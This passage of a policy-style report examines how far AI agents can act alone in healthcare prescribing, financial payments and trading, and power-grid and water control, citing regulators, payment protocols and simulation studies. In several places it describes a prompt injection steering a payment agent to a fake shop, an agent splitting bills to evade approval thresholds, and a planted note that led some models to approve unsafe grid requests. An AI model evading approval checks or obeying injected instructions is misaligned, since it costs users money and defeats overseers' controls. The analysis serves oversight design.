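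Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, may also affect which uses spread. In July 2026 it proposed a separate payment category for clinical software. The category covers 21 services, including reading electrocardiograms and retinal photographs, neither of which is done by an agent that manages treatment. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that paying for each use could encourage overuse, because each extra run of the software costs almost nothing.

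### Which clinical tasks pass first

The first prescribing tasks that agents do alone will probably be renewing low-risk drugs for stable patients and prescribing creams for mild skin conditions. Doctors can write down most of the rules for both, and a mistake usually does little harm. Agents could then adjust doses where a sensor reports the effect quickly and a doctor has set limits for that patient. Blood thinners, new diagnoses in people with several illnesses, and most hospital dosing will take longer.

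The lack of outcome data is the biggest obstacle to giving AI harder tasks. Doctors agree with Doctronic's AI fairly often, but nobody has shown that its patients do as well as those whose doctors renew their drugs. Liability is a smaller obstacle for now because Utah has required insurance and kept patients' right to sue. But insurers will want the same outcome data before they cover riskier drugs cheaply. Federal law matters more for national expansion than for a pilot that the FDA has chosen to leave alone.

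Better access to records would help with two of these problems. A kidney test in the record could prevent a dangerous renewal, and a later hospital admission could reveal that a renewal had gone wrong. Utah's October agreements with Intermountain Health and University of Utah Health, two large hospital systems, may be more useful than another small pilot because hospitals see injuries that a refill company would never hear about.

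## Finance: agents that pay, trade and advise

Financial mistakes are usually easier to find than medical ones, and the bank can often get the money back. But some losses are as hard to reverse as a drug dose that has already been given, and a few can ruin a firm within minutes.

| Task | Loss from one error | Chance of undoing it | What software does without approval today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back-office checks | Staff time, or a batch of wrongly blocked cards | Good, often within hours | Reads documents, looks for fraud, drafts reports |
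| Consumer payments | The price of a purchase | Good with a card, poor with digital currency | Pays for data and online services from a funded wallet |
| Advice and credit | A bad loan, or savings in an unsuitable investment | Slow, and often only through compensation | Older scoring models decide some card and car loans; newer agents mostly draft |
| Trading and treasury | Up to hundreds of millions of dollars | Poor once someone else has the money | Conventional algorithms trade; newer agents research and prepare orders |

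### What agents already do

Agents in finance have gone furthest in back-office work. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, describes an example in the June draft of its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). A large international bank runs an agent that continuously looks for new kinds of fraud and writes rules to catch them. The bank's fraud team approves every rule before it takes effect. The agent has helped write or update three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules. Over half a year, fraud losses were more than 20% lower than in the same period a year earlier, though some of the drop may have other causes.

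An insurer in the same draft receives about 4,000 requests a month for preliminary quotes. Its AI drafts each assessment in about 45 seconds, and underwriters review it. Staff used to take one to three days. The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) reports that JPMorgan was using agents for back-office work in December 2025 and NatWest was testing them on complaints.

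Shopping agents have mostly left it to the customer to confirm a purchase. OpenAI's Instant Checkout, launched in September 2025, let ChatGPT users in the United States buy from Etsy sellers, but the user confirmed each order.

Lenders that let software decide applications without human review usually use an older kind of machine learning. The FSB reports that several banks use such models to approve or decline card and car-loan applications. Language models instead prepare cases for people to decide. One regional bank's assistant cut the time needed for a preliminary credit proposal from more than a day to 15 minutes, but it extracted financial data with just over 80% accuracy, so loan officers still have many errors to correct.

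Of the small-business loans that went bad at another bank, its model flagged over 95% at least three months before the borrowers had trouble repaying. The bank adds that over 80% of the borrowers identified as at risk avoided default. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because it is unclear how many would have recovered anyway.

The FSB found little evidence of generative AI working fully autonomously in trading. Firms are exploring agents that scan the news, generate signals and prepare instructions. Agents have more freedom in decentralised finance, where programs on a public blockchain take the place of banks and exchanges. In *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, Gong (2026) expects experiments to start there because software can already control a wallet without opening an account or passing identity checks, but the lack of checks doesn't make those experiments safer.

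### What the adoption surveys count

In a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 52% of financial-sector respondents reported active agentic adoption. TechCentral (2026) breaks this down into 29% running pilots and 23% "scaling or transforming". Firms in either category may still require human approval before an agent acts. The bank with the fraud agent, for example, could truthfully report that it is "scaling or transforming" even though a person approves every rule.

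The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms' conduct, asked UK firms about autonomy more directly in a survey. Gong reports that in 2024, 75% of firms used AI and 55% of their uses involved some automated decision-making, but only a small share were fully autonomous. By 2026 the share of firms using AI had risen to 86%, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). That figure covers everything from credit scores to chatbots, so we can infer very little from it about agents acting alone.

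### How an agent pays

If a customer asks an agent to buy running shoes for up to £90 by Friday, the shop and the bank need to know what the customer allowed, including the spending limit, and whether the agent is genuine. Technology and payment companies have published several protocols (shared technical rules) that let them check this.

Under the first version of Google's Agent Payments Protocol, from September 2025, a customer can give permission, called a mandate, in two ways. A customer who is present signs the finished basket, with the exact items and price, while one who will be away signs an instruction in advance, which can limit the price, the kind of goods and the time. The signature is cryptographic, so the shop or bank can detect any later change to the text. A separate record shows the card network and the bank that an agent took part and whether the customer was present.

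The agent can prove its identity with Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, published in October 2025. The agent signs its requests to the shop's website with a private key, and the shop checks the signature against a registered agent's public key. Each signature applies to one site and expires quickly, so a thief can't copy it and use it elsewhere.

The spending limit can be built into the payment credential. In the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and the payment company Stripe published in September 2025, the agent receives a token instead of the card number. The token works only at one shop, up to a set amount and until a set time. If the agent tries to pay £120 with a £90 token, the payment fails, regardless of why the agent attempted it.

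Coinbase's x402 protocol handles small payments between machines. A website responds to an agent's request with a price, the agent signs a payment in a stablecoin (a digital currency tied to an ordinary one), and the site delivers the data after checking the payment. The agent can do this thousands of times a day without a person involved, as long as its wallet has money in it. Nobody can reverse a completed payment on the blockchain, so the buyer gets a refund only if the seller chooses to give one.

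The mandate, the signed requests, the token and the shop's receipt form the audit trail. Gong argues that the trail has to show that every significant step stayed within the mandate, because the agent may rely on a model, a data supplier, a wallet operator and other agents. But even a perfect trail proves only what the customer signed. If the agent misunderstands the conversation and drafts the wrong instruction, and the customer signs it without reading closely, the customer will get the wrong shoes even though every signature is valid.

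### Who refunds a wrong payment

A payment that stays within the limits is a harder case. Suppose a prompt injection on a web page leads the agent to a fake shop, which charges £85 using a working token and a valid mandate, then sends nothing.

British banks must refund payments that the customer didn't authorise, usually by the end of the next business day. This customer did authorise the agent to buy shoes, so the bank could refuse. Since October 2024, banks have also had to reimburse most people whom criminals trick into making a bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim, but lawmakers and regulators designed that rule for cases where the criminal deceives a person rather than software. A customer who paid by card can dispute the charge because the goods never arrived, so cards are the safest payment method for agents to start with.

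American rules have a similar gap. Under Regulation E, which covers electronic transfers from consumers' accounts, a transfer generally doesn't count as unauthorised if the customer gave the card or password to the person who made it, unless the customer had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's instructions. The regulation doesn't mention software agents, and if a customer gives an agent a banking password, the bank may treat the agent's mistakes as the customer's own.

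Payment Expert (2026) reported in March that the UK's Financial Conduct Authority would consider whether agent payments need new or changed regulation, and that consent, liability and accountability were unresolved. A UK government consultation also covers authentication and liability, according to Buckingham Capital Consulting. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that British firms that start payments from a customer's bank account need the customer's explicit consent, and that people responsible for agent payments need a level of control that seems to conflict with the agent's autonomy. A narrow advance mandate might satisfy both requirements, but a broad one such as "buy whatever I need" probably wouldn't.

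Banks and agent developers can also divide losses by contract. Freshfields (2026) warns that these contracts must comply with data protection law, and asks whether a bank's duty to retail customers might oblige it to accommodate their agents. A £90 cap protects each customer well, but if a flaw in one popular agent sent a million customers to fake shops, someone would have to cover up to £90 million in losses.

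### When a person must approve

The FSB drafted 12 practices for banks, insurers and other financial firms. Four cover governance of the whole organisation, six cover how firms manage particular AI uses, and two cover cyber risks and outside suppliers. They aren't binding, and the FSB expects firms to apply them in proportion to the risk.

In its June draft, the FSB says firms should give each agent its own identifier, list the actions it may not take, and keep a record of its transactions. For payments, especially those made with customers' money, the options include requiring one or two people to approve any payment above a certain value, or allowing only a person to send the instruction to the payment system. The FSB also wants firms to investigate reviewers who approve everything an agent recommends.

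Requiring two people to approve a payment doesn't guarantee that they will catch an error. In August 2020, Citibank meant to pass on about $7.8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon, but sent them nearly $900 million, mostly the bank's own money. Three people had approved the payment. Some lenders kept about $500 million, and Citibank won the right to recover it on appeal two years later.

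The FSB published the final text on 15 October. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the FSB strengthened its advice on agents. The advice now calls more intensive human oversight critical in higher-risk uses and asks firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for human approval. The Greek outlet Infocom adds that the intensity of oversight should depend on how material, risky, autonomous, complex and explainable each use is.

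If only the size of a payment triggers a request for approval, an agent could evade it by splitting bills, as the hospital's agent did. The bank would need to add up payments to the same supplier, and also ask for approval when the payee is new or the agent has gained access to another tool.

Triggers for human review matter because people can't approve every action an agent takes. If a bank's agents made a million payments a day and each review took two minutes, the bank would need more than 4,000 reviewers working eight-hour days. If triggers selected 1% of payments for review, it would need about 42. A speaker quoted by Pinsent Masons called a human in the loop for all agent actions "unlikely to be realistic", and The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* (2026) describes the June draft as a response to the same limit. But a monitoring model may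 have the same blind spots as the agent it monitors.

The FSB also dropped its draft's suggestion of adapting human-resources controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees". The final text warns that agents don't reason like humans and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes a further warning that an agent's actions and capabilities can change when it gets new tools or prompts. Dropping the suggestion was sensible. A manager trusts an employee with larger sums partly because last year's good conduct predicts this year's, and partly because the employee could lose their job. Neither reason applies to an agent whose supplier may replace its model next month.

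In its reply to the draft, the Global Financial Markets Association, an industry group, asked authorities to keep the practices flexible and not turn them into prescriptive rules (GFMA (2026)). Flexibility lets a small insurer avoid controls designed for a global bank. It also means the FSB's text sets no amount above which a payment needs approval, so two similar banks could set approval thresholds a hundredfold apart and both claim to follow it.

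### British and American rules

Britain has so far applied its existing rules to agents. The July 2026 Mills Review, which the FCA's board commissioned, examined how AI could reshape retail finance by 2030. The FCA is acting on six of the review's seven recommendations. It also plans a framework for agentic finance that would cover agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, according to the National Law Review (2026).

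In October the FCA published examples of good and poor practice, with 20 short case studies (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking*, 2026). Some firms had deployed AI before deciding who was responsible for it. Staff had no clear way to escalate risks when they appeared (National Law Review, *AI in UK Financial Services*, 2026). The FCA also wants firms to report significant AI failures and near misses.

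By early November, the FCA and the regulators for competition, data protection and communications had jointly stated that organisations deploying agents remain responsible for them under existing law (Poultney, 2026).

The FCA's November guidance covers agents that move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions. The Paypers reports that a company may need authorisation for these activities even if it calls itself a technology provider. A regulated firm and its senior managers remain responsible for an agent bought from another company. Under the guidance, firms should also prepare for customers' own agents by deciding how to recognise them, what they may do and whether to accept their payments. The guidance makes clear who answers to the regulator, but not who bears the loss when the customer's agent and the bank's agent both contribute to an error.

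Some AI investment advice already falls outside these rules. The FCA found that four in five less experienced investors aged 18 to 40 had used AI to help them invest, but only 40% of consumers recognised that they would have no recourse if they acted on a general-purpose tool's advice.

American regulators have also relied mainly on general duties. FINRA, the industry body that oversees brokers, warned in its *Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* of December 2025 that agents might act without human validation, exceed their intended authority and be hard to audit. It suggested that brokers consider limiting and recording what agents do, and setting points where a person steps in. Brokers' automatic order limits apply whether a person or an agent creates the order. The federal bank regulators revised their guidance on model risk in April 2026 but left generative and agentic AI outside its scope.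 US banks therefore have less specific federal guidance on testing agents than on testing credit-scoring formulas.

### When many agents act alike

All of these rules apply to firms individually, but a market can fail even if every firm's agent passes its own tests. Suppose 1,000 firms each run a trading agent that has a 1% chance each day of misreading the news and selling $10 million of shares. If the mistakes are independent, about ten agents sell on a typical day, and more than 25 sell on the same day less than once a century. If the agents all share a model and make the same mistake at the same time, none of them sell on 99 days out of 100, and on the other day they sell $10 billion together. Each firm measures the same 1% error rate in both cases.

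Real agents would fall somewhere in between. For N agents with error rate p and correlation ρ between any two of them, the standard deviation of the number that err is

√(N p (1 − p) [1 + (N − 1)ρ])

That is about three agents with no correlation, but about 32 with a correlation of only 0.1. Even a weak tendency to make the same mistakes therefore makes the market's bad days about ten times worse, and the tendency was stronger in the 71 models that Kim and colleagues tested.

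Trading agents can cause harm without making mistakes, because selling when prices fall can be prudent for one fund but disastrous when hundreds do it at once. In *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo studied several days on which funds with similar computer-driven strategies lost heavily while the wider market moved little. They suggested that one large fund had sold quickly, pushing prices against the others, which then sold too. The FSB worries that shared models, data and infrastructure could produce similar herding and leave markets short of buyers under stress.

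Experiments give some grounds for optimism about herding. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee repeated a classic laboratory study with language models as the traders. Each trader gets a private clue about an asset's value, sees what earlier traders did, and then decides whether to trade. The models relied on their own clues more than people had, so they herded less often. But when the researchers explicitly told them to maximise profit, they could be led to herd in situations where following others was profitable.

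The experiment is good evidence about imitation, but it gives each trader a separate clue. In a real market, many agents may read the same announcement. If they run on the same model, they could reach the same conclusion before seeing each other trade.

*Can Large Language Models Trade?* (Lopez-Lira, 2025) simulated a stock market in which language-model agents kept to their assigned strategies, so some bought cheap shares while others chased rising prices. Firms could therefore get different behaviour from the same model by giving it different instructions and data. The simulated market still produced bubbles, and Lopez-Lira warned that similar models might react alike.

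Dou, Goldstein and Ji found another kind of coordination in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*. Without communicating, their simulated traders learned by trial and reward to hold back from competing with one another, and they earned more than they would have under competition. The traders were simple learning programs, not language-model agents, but the result suggests that testing one agent on its own would miss this kind of coordination.

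Herding by trading agents is mostly a future risk, because language models do so little autonomous trading today. People herd too, and circuit breakers can stop a crash that machines start. But the risk could grow unnoticed, since no firm knows which models its rivals use. The FCA is building an agent to supervise about 9,000 small firms that report wholesale trades, and its officials see data from across the market. A supervisor with that access could test for herding by giving many firms' agents the same invented news and counting how many would sell.

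### What holds back each task

For back-office checks, the gate is an error rate the bank sets itself. The bank can test a proposed fraud rule on last month's transactions, count the genuine customers the rule would have blocked, and withdraw a live rule within minutes if it goes wrong. Banks could soon spot-check rules instead of approving every one, at least for rules that affect few customers.

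Liability is the main obstacle to letting agents make consumer payments. Payment tokens already cap the loss, and shops can check an agent's identity, but banks have little reason to accept agents until they know who bears the loss when an agent pays a fake shop. Card purchases will probably come first because cards already have a dispute process. Bank transfers will probably follow once regulators decide what counts as consent to a payment made by an agent.

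Agents that give financial advice or make credit decisions will take longer to trust because evidence about outcomes arrives slowly. A loan may take years to go bad, and a lender never learns how the applicants it refused would have repaid. Someone must also be accountable for the decision. US lenders have to give specific reasons for refusing credit, and British firms generally need authorisation to give personal investment advice. Lenders could let agents adjust small credit card limits fairly early, since they can reverse the changes, but trusting an agent with a pension will take much longer.

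In treasury and trading, how soon an agent can act on its own depends on how much it could lose. A firm can safely let an agent move cash between the firm's own accounts well before it lets one pay outsiders, because the money stays in the firm. A trading firm can let an agent trade within a limit if the firm's capital could absorb the losses and the system actually blocks orders over the limit. Neither restriction protects the market from many agents selling at once, and no firm can show on its own that this risk is under control.

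## Infrastructure: power grids, water and industrial control

Engineers can calculate fairly accurately how a power grid will respond when someone disconnects a line, which nobody can do for a market when hundreds of agents sell at once. Grids, waterworks and factories also have devices that shut off equipment in danger, whoever gave the command. Predictable behavior and protective devices should both make it easier to let an agent act. But one mistake can black out a city, and some people will try to cause one.

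### Four layers of control

Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment. Engineers usually arrange these computers in layers, and an agent could do a different job in each.

| Layer | What it does | How fast | What an agent could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Schedules maintenance, power stations and new connections | Hours to years | Run studies and draft schedules |
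| Control room | Staff watch the system and send commands | Seconds to hours | Advise staff, or send commands itself |
| Automatic controllers | Hold voltage, pressure or flow at a chosen value, the set-point | Milliseconds to minutes | Choose the set-points |
| Independent protection | Trips (disconnects) equipment in danger | Often within a tenth of a second | Very little |

Planning is the easiest place to start because engineers have plenty of time to find a mistake before anyone builds anything. *Grid-Mind* (2026) describes an agent that studies how a new connection would affect the grid and compares the results with limits based on North American planning standards.

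An agent can advise operators in a power grid's control room. For example, *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* (2026) trains a model to propose to operators which lines to open when a utility cuts power to prevent wildfires. The model writes its plan in a fixed format that software can check.

Replacing protective relays with AI agents makes little sense. A relay has to disconnect a short circuit in about a tenth of a second, and relays already do this well by applying simple rules to what they measure. Language models are much slower. When they repaired simulated grids in *Grid-Agent* (Zhang, Saber and colleagues, 2025), the fastest took almost six seconds on average and the larger ones more than 16.

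### What independent protection can and can't prevent

Suppose an agent chooses the pressure in a water main, and a mechanical valve opens if the pressure gets too high. The pipe then won't burst even if the agent asks for a dangerous pressure. This works only if the valve doesn't depend on the agent's sensors and the agent can't change the valve's setting.

But protection leaves a smaller safety margin when an agent relies on it too often. Suppose an agent changes a set-point every five minutes, or about 105,000 times a year, and one change in 10,000 is dangerous. Protection then has to act about ten times a year. If it fails once in 1,000 demands, an accident happens about once a century. A human operator who needed it once in ten years would have an accident about once in 10,000 years. The safety integrity levels for rarely needed functions also assume no more than one demand a year, so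 engineers would have to reassess the protection before this agent took over.

Protection also can't stop commands that are harmful but permitted. In December 2015 attackers took over the control software of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and opened circuit breakers, cutting off about 225,000 customers. Operators open breakers every day, and a relay doesn't intervene when nothing is overheating. An agent could cause similar harm by mistake. It might open ten lines over an afternoon, keeping every remaining line within its limits each time, but leave so little spare capacity that the next lightning strike blacks out the area. Limiting how many lines the agent may open in a day would help, as would checking spare capacity.

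Water systems often give people more time to respond. In 2021 someone raised the sodium hydroxide setting at a treatment plant in Oldsmar, Florida, from 100 to 11,100 parts per million. An operator saw the change and reversed it. Officials said the water would have taken more than a day to reach customers and that other checks would have caught the problem. It is unclear whether an intruder or an employee changed the setting. A fixed maximum dose in the controller would have blocked the change in either case.

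### One switching decision

Suppose a town draws 180 megawatts (MW) through three identical lines, each able to carry 100 MW. An agent proposes opening one line so that a crew can repair it. Before the command reaches the breaker, software runs a power-flow calculation, which solves an equation like this for every connection point, or bus:

Pᵢ = Vᵢ Σⱼ Vⱼ [Gᵢⱼ cos(θᵢ − θⱼ) + Bᵢⱼ sin(θᵢ − θⱼ)]

Pᵢ is the power entering the grid at bus i. V is the voltage at each bus, and θ is its phase angle, which describes the timing of the alternating current. G and B describe the lines between the buses. A second equation covers reactive power, which strongly affects voltage. The software finds the voltages and angles that satisfy both equations at every bus, then calculates how much power each line carries.

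Many grids aim to keep voltage between 0.95 and 1.05 times its normal value. For this town, the results might look like this.

| Lines in service | Load on each line | Voltage in the town | Within limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three, as now | 60 MW | 0.98 | Yes |
| Two, after the agent's action | 90 MW | 0.97 | Yes |
| One, if another line then fails | 180 MW | 0.94 | No, on both counts |

Grid operators normally require the system to survive the loss of any one line or generator, a rule called N-1, so the software rejects the action. A check that looked only at the second row would approve it. The agent can then propose doing the repair at night, when the town draws 90 MW. If another line fails then, the last one carries 90 MW and the voltage is about 0.97, so the software approves.

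The calculation depends on accurate data. If the lines can really carry only 83 MW, the night-time plan isn't safe either. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) cites an earlier safety check for grid agents that approved 30% of unsafe actions when its line ratings were 20% too high. The calculation also describes the grid only after it has settled, so it leaves out the swings in the first seconds after a switch opens.

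Some checks use a faster, simplified calculation. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) uses one to test agents, and warns that it leaves out voltage and reactive power and can't replace a full security analysis. In the town's case, this calculation would find the overloaded line but not the low voltage.

Real control rooms have had trouble with their data too. On 14 August 2003, the calculation that a regional operator in the American Midwest used to monitor its grid failed because its model did not show that one line was out of service. An analyst corrected the model but forgot to turn the automatic runs back on. These failures were among the causes of a blackout later that day that cut off power to about 50 million people.

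### When the agent and the check share bad data

Xia measured the effect of bad data using a simulated local grid with 123 buses and 26 solar installations. Each request was to let some solar installations export more power, which raises the voltage. Xia chose 1,654 requests that would leave the voltage close to the limit, so the failure rates are much higher than they would be in ordinary operation.

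With accurate data, a power-flow check approved 3% of the unsafe requests. When an attacker falsified the solar installations' readings, it approved 95%. Software that looks for inconsistent measurements rarely helped, because the false readings agreed with one another.

Xia then added voltage readings from customers' meters, which the attacker didn't control, and a small trial step to see whether the grid responded as predicted.

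| Problem | Unsafe requests approved by the ordinary check | With independent meters and a trial step |
|---|---|---|
| Falsified solar readings | 95% | 3% |
| A solar installation recorded on the wrong phase (one of the supply's three circuits) | 42% | 12% |
| Wrong electrical data for a line | 24% | 10% |
| Wrong position reported for a voltage regulator | 14% | 1% |

The stricter check also rejected 22% of safe requests when the data were accurate, up from 3%. In a later test, attackers who adapted to it got 20% of unsafe requests through. It still did far better than the ordinary check, mostly because its evidence came from a different source. Feeding the same meter readings into the original estimate helped much less, because the false readings outweighed them.

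This is a common-mode failure, as when an agent and its checker share a blind spot, but here the checker is a correct physical calculation. Wrong records are almost as worrying as attacks because they can cause the same failure without an attacker. A utility that wants to let an agent switch lines may have to spend more on meters and correcting its records than on the agent.

### How agents do on simulated grids and plants

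Agents do badly when they try to calculate power flows themselves. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on this task with a 118-bus grid. When the model worked alone, its average error was 99 MW per line. With a power-flow program, the average error was 0.0025 MW, which mostly shows that the model could run the program and copy its results correctly.

Deciding what to do with the results is harder. In the same tutorial, an agent built on GPT-4o, a much older model, attempted 39 grid scenarios, most of them faults. It could run simulations and try repairs, and it removed every violation in 17 scenarios, compared with three for the model alone. Its success rate fell from 62% on a 14-bus grid to 23% on a 57-bus grid, and real transmission grids have thousands of buses.

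Zhang and colleagues got better results by having one agent plan and another test the plan on a copy of the grid and undo it if it didn't help. Four of the six models they tested fixed every scenario, while the two smallest fixed 63% and 44%. But they describe only seven scenarios, on grids of up to 69 buses. A perfect record on seven independent cases is consistent with a failure rate as high as 35%.

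Mylonas and colleagues tested whether agents can identify dangerous power line failures before they happen. On a 39-bus grid, an agent could check 80 of the 1,035 possible pairs of line failures and had to find the 20 worst. GPT-5.5 found 30% of them on average. A simple rule of checking the most heavily loaded lines first found 52%, and random choice found 8%. The agents could also change the output of power stations to reduce the danger, but none of the language models tried. Stronger models have come out since, but a utility would need a good reason to use one where a simple rule works better.

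Xia's more recent tests, from November 2026, are more encouraging. Three Claude models handled the solar requests and could choose to read independent meters. A simple program that trusted the grid data approved every unsafe request under attack. The Claude models read the meters in at least 89% of cases, and none of their decisions on 174 unsafe requests under attack broke the voltage limit.

However, when a planted note said that verification wasn't needed, Claude Haiku 5.5 approved two of 29 unsafe requests, Sonnet 5.5 approved one, and Opus 5.5 approved none. The models also released only 68–76% of the solar power they safely could have.

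Xia also gave Haiku and Sonnet the stricter check as a tool. They used it in at least 93% of cases. Making it compulsory didn't reduce violations, because nearly all of them came from actions the check had wrongly approved. A compulsory check is still worth having, because it stopped a program that never checked anything. But once an agent uses the check voluntarily, better meters and records will probably help more than stricter rules.

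In *GridAnchor*'s (2026) simulation, unguarded agents carried out an average of 37.7 actions per run based on hallucinated information. The paper's safeguard stopped all of them. A plain safety filter also kept voltages within limits, but it curtailed more energy and couldn't identify which agent had failed. A utility might reasonably accept those drawbacks for a filter that engineers can understand completely.

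Work on industrial plants follows the same approach. In *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) have a language model propose how to recover from a fault without shutting the plant down, and a separate program or simulation checks each proposal before it takes effect. *From Detection to Action* (2026) adds a safe fallback for when no plan passes the checks. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025) identifies its agent's dependence on a commercial cloud service as a practical difficulty. A plant can't wait for an internet connection to return before dealing with a fault, so ordinary controllers have to be able to take over.

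### Where AI already acts alone

In 2018, Google put an AI system in direct control of cooling in several of its data centres. Every five minutes it reads thousands of sensors, predicts how different settings would affect energy use, and chooses the best one within safety limits. The local control system checks the choice again before applying it. The AI discards low-confidence actions, and staff can switch back to ordinary controls at any time. Google reported that energy savings grew from 12% to about 30% within months.

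For years, mobile phone networks have automatically adjusted how they pass calls and share traffic between masts. Operators set the permitted range for each adjustment and can reverse a change if more calls drop.

Some local power grids can also find a fault, isolate it and reconnect nearby customers without waiting for an operator. The US Department of Energy reported in 2014 that such systems cut the number of customers affected by an outage by up to 45%.

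None of these systems needs a language model. They choose from a short list of actions and get feedback within minutes on whether the action worked. If cooling gets worse, the data centre can go back to its old settings before the servers overheat. A language-model agent could probably do similar work under the same limits, but the older software often does it more cheaply already.

### What the authorities allow

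In December 2025, nine security agencies from seven countries, led by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. It covers AI in the systems that run water, power and other essential services. The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these systems. They place language models mainly in business networks, and simpler predictive models closer to the equipment.

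The guidance is voluntary and doesn't forbid AI control. It advises operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, to set thresholds at which the system returns to ordinary automation or manual control, and to log the AI's actions under its own identity. It also warns that staff may lose the skills they need to run the plant by hand.

The agencies prefer plants to push data out to an AI system without giving it lasting access to the control network. A system that only gives advice can work this way, but the recommendation is especially hard to reconcile with an agent that sends commands, because it needs access to that network. The best compromise may be to follow the principle of least privilege and give the agent a narrow channel for a few permitted commands.

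Attackers are the main reason for such caution. *CISA and Partners Publish Guidance on the Principles for the Secure Integration* (2025), from WaterISAC, the water sector's centre for sharing security information, warns that attackers increasingly target industrial control systems. They can also reach the systems meant to keep a plant safe. In 2017, intruders got into the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant and were discovered only after the plant shut down unexpectedly.

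Grid and nuclear regulators mostly control who may operate the equipment. North American reliability standards require certified human operators in the control rooms that run the main transmission grid. An agent can advise these operators, and automatic controls are allowed, but an agent can't replace an operator. US rules have likewise long allowed only licensed people to work a reactor's controls. A presidential order in May 2025 required the US nuclear regulator to revise its rules within 18 months, so the details may change.

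American, British and Canadian nuclear regulators published joint considerations for AI in 2024. The regulators classify uses by how serious a failure would be and how much autonomy the AI has. This approach would let a plant use AI to sort maintenance reports long before it could use AI to control a reactor.

The EU's AI Act treats AI as high-risk if it is a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Providers of such systems must manage risks, keep logs, allow for human oversight, and show that the system is accurate and secure. They can generally assess their own compliance without an outside body. An agent that monitors water pressure to prevent an accident probably counts as high-risk, but one that only schedules maintenance crews may not.

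These duties were due to start in August 2026. An amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. Until then, European utilities have to follow existing safety and cybersecurity law, but they have less guidance on what evidence they need for an AI system.

### Does infrastructure come last?

Trust gaps will probably close slowly for the riskiest parts of infrastructure control. Blackouts are too rare for an agent that restores power to build a record of real cases, and simulations are least reliable when equipment has failed and nobody knows which measurements to trust. CISA notes that many control systems rely on old equipment without standard data formats, and that AI may not meet these systems' strict timing and safety requirements. Replacing the equipment can take years, and certification adds more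 time, as it did for automatic landing.

Other parts of infrastructure could be handed to autonomous agents fairly early. When an agent chooses set-points for a building's cooling, or decides how much solar power a neighbourhood can export, sensors show the effect within minutes. Engineers can calculate the likely effect beforehand and limit it if the calculation is wrong. In that respect the job is easier than setting an insulin dose from a patient's notes, since nobody has a comparably good model of the patient.

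A sensible utility would therefore first use agents for planning studies and advice, then let them make small, reversible changes to set-points, and later let them do routine switching on local grids with good meters. It should let them do switching on the main transmission grid only after they have a long record on local grids. Even then, it should not give them access to the protection relays.

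## How much autonomy users, firms and insurers accept today

Programmers decide many times a day whether a coding agent may run a command, while a utility can spend years deciding whether an agent may switch power lines. The coding software records programmers' choices, which show how much autonomy people accept. These records are weaker evidence that agents deserve that autonomy, because people also approve requests when they are tired, in a hurry or using the default settings.

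### What people and firms allow

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and 998,481 tool calls (single actions, such as running a program) by customers' agents built on Anthropic's models. Users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without having to approve any of its actions in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users.

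Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in. That is plausible, but experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, and people who distrust the agent probably stop using it long before their 750th session.

The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. The longest turn in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was steady, without a jump at each model release, so habit or better software probably explains part of it.

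Among the customers' tool calls, 73% seemed to have a person involved and only 0.8% seemed irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 calls. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones, where mistakes are probably harder to spot. Claude classified the calls itself and tended to overestimate human involvement. Nearly half the calls were for software engineering, so the averages are weak evidence about hospitals or power grids.

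Companies that build agents for particular jobs give them less autonomy. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh et al., 2025) draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 practitioners, conducted between April and November 2025, and concentrates on 86 systems in production or pilot use. Of the 60 systems with data on how many steps they ran before a person intervened, 68% ran for about ten or fewer, and 47% for fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 teams fixed the order of the work in advance. For example, an agent that helps clinicians obtain insurance approval always looks up the patient's cover, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks.

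Many respondents came from the researchers' own networks, and these percentages may be out of date because models have improved since. But the teams kept people involved mainly because few of their tasks had a fast automatic check, and that reason still applies. The insurance agent's team learned of some errors only through financial losses or delayed approvals.

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports newer figures from a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people. Among companies with at least $1 billion in revenue, 40% were scaling agents in May and June 2026, up from 27% a year earlier. The share stayed at 22% among smaller companies. As in the Cambridge survey of financial firms, "scaling" doesn't mean the agents act without approval.

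### Earned trust and tired approval

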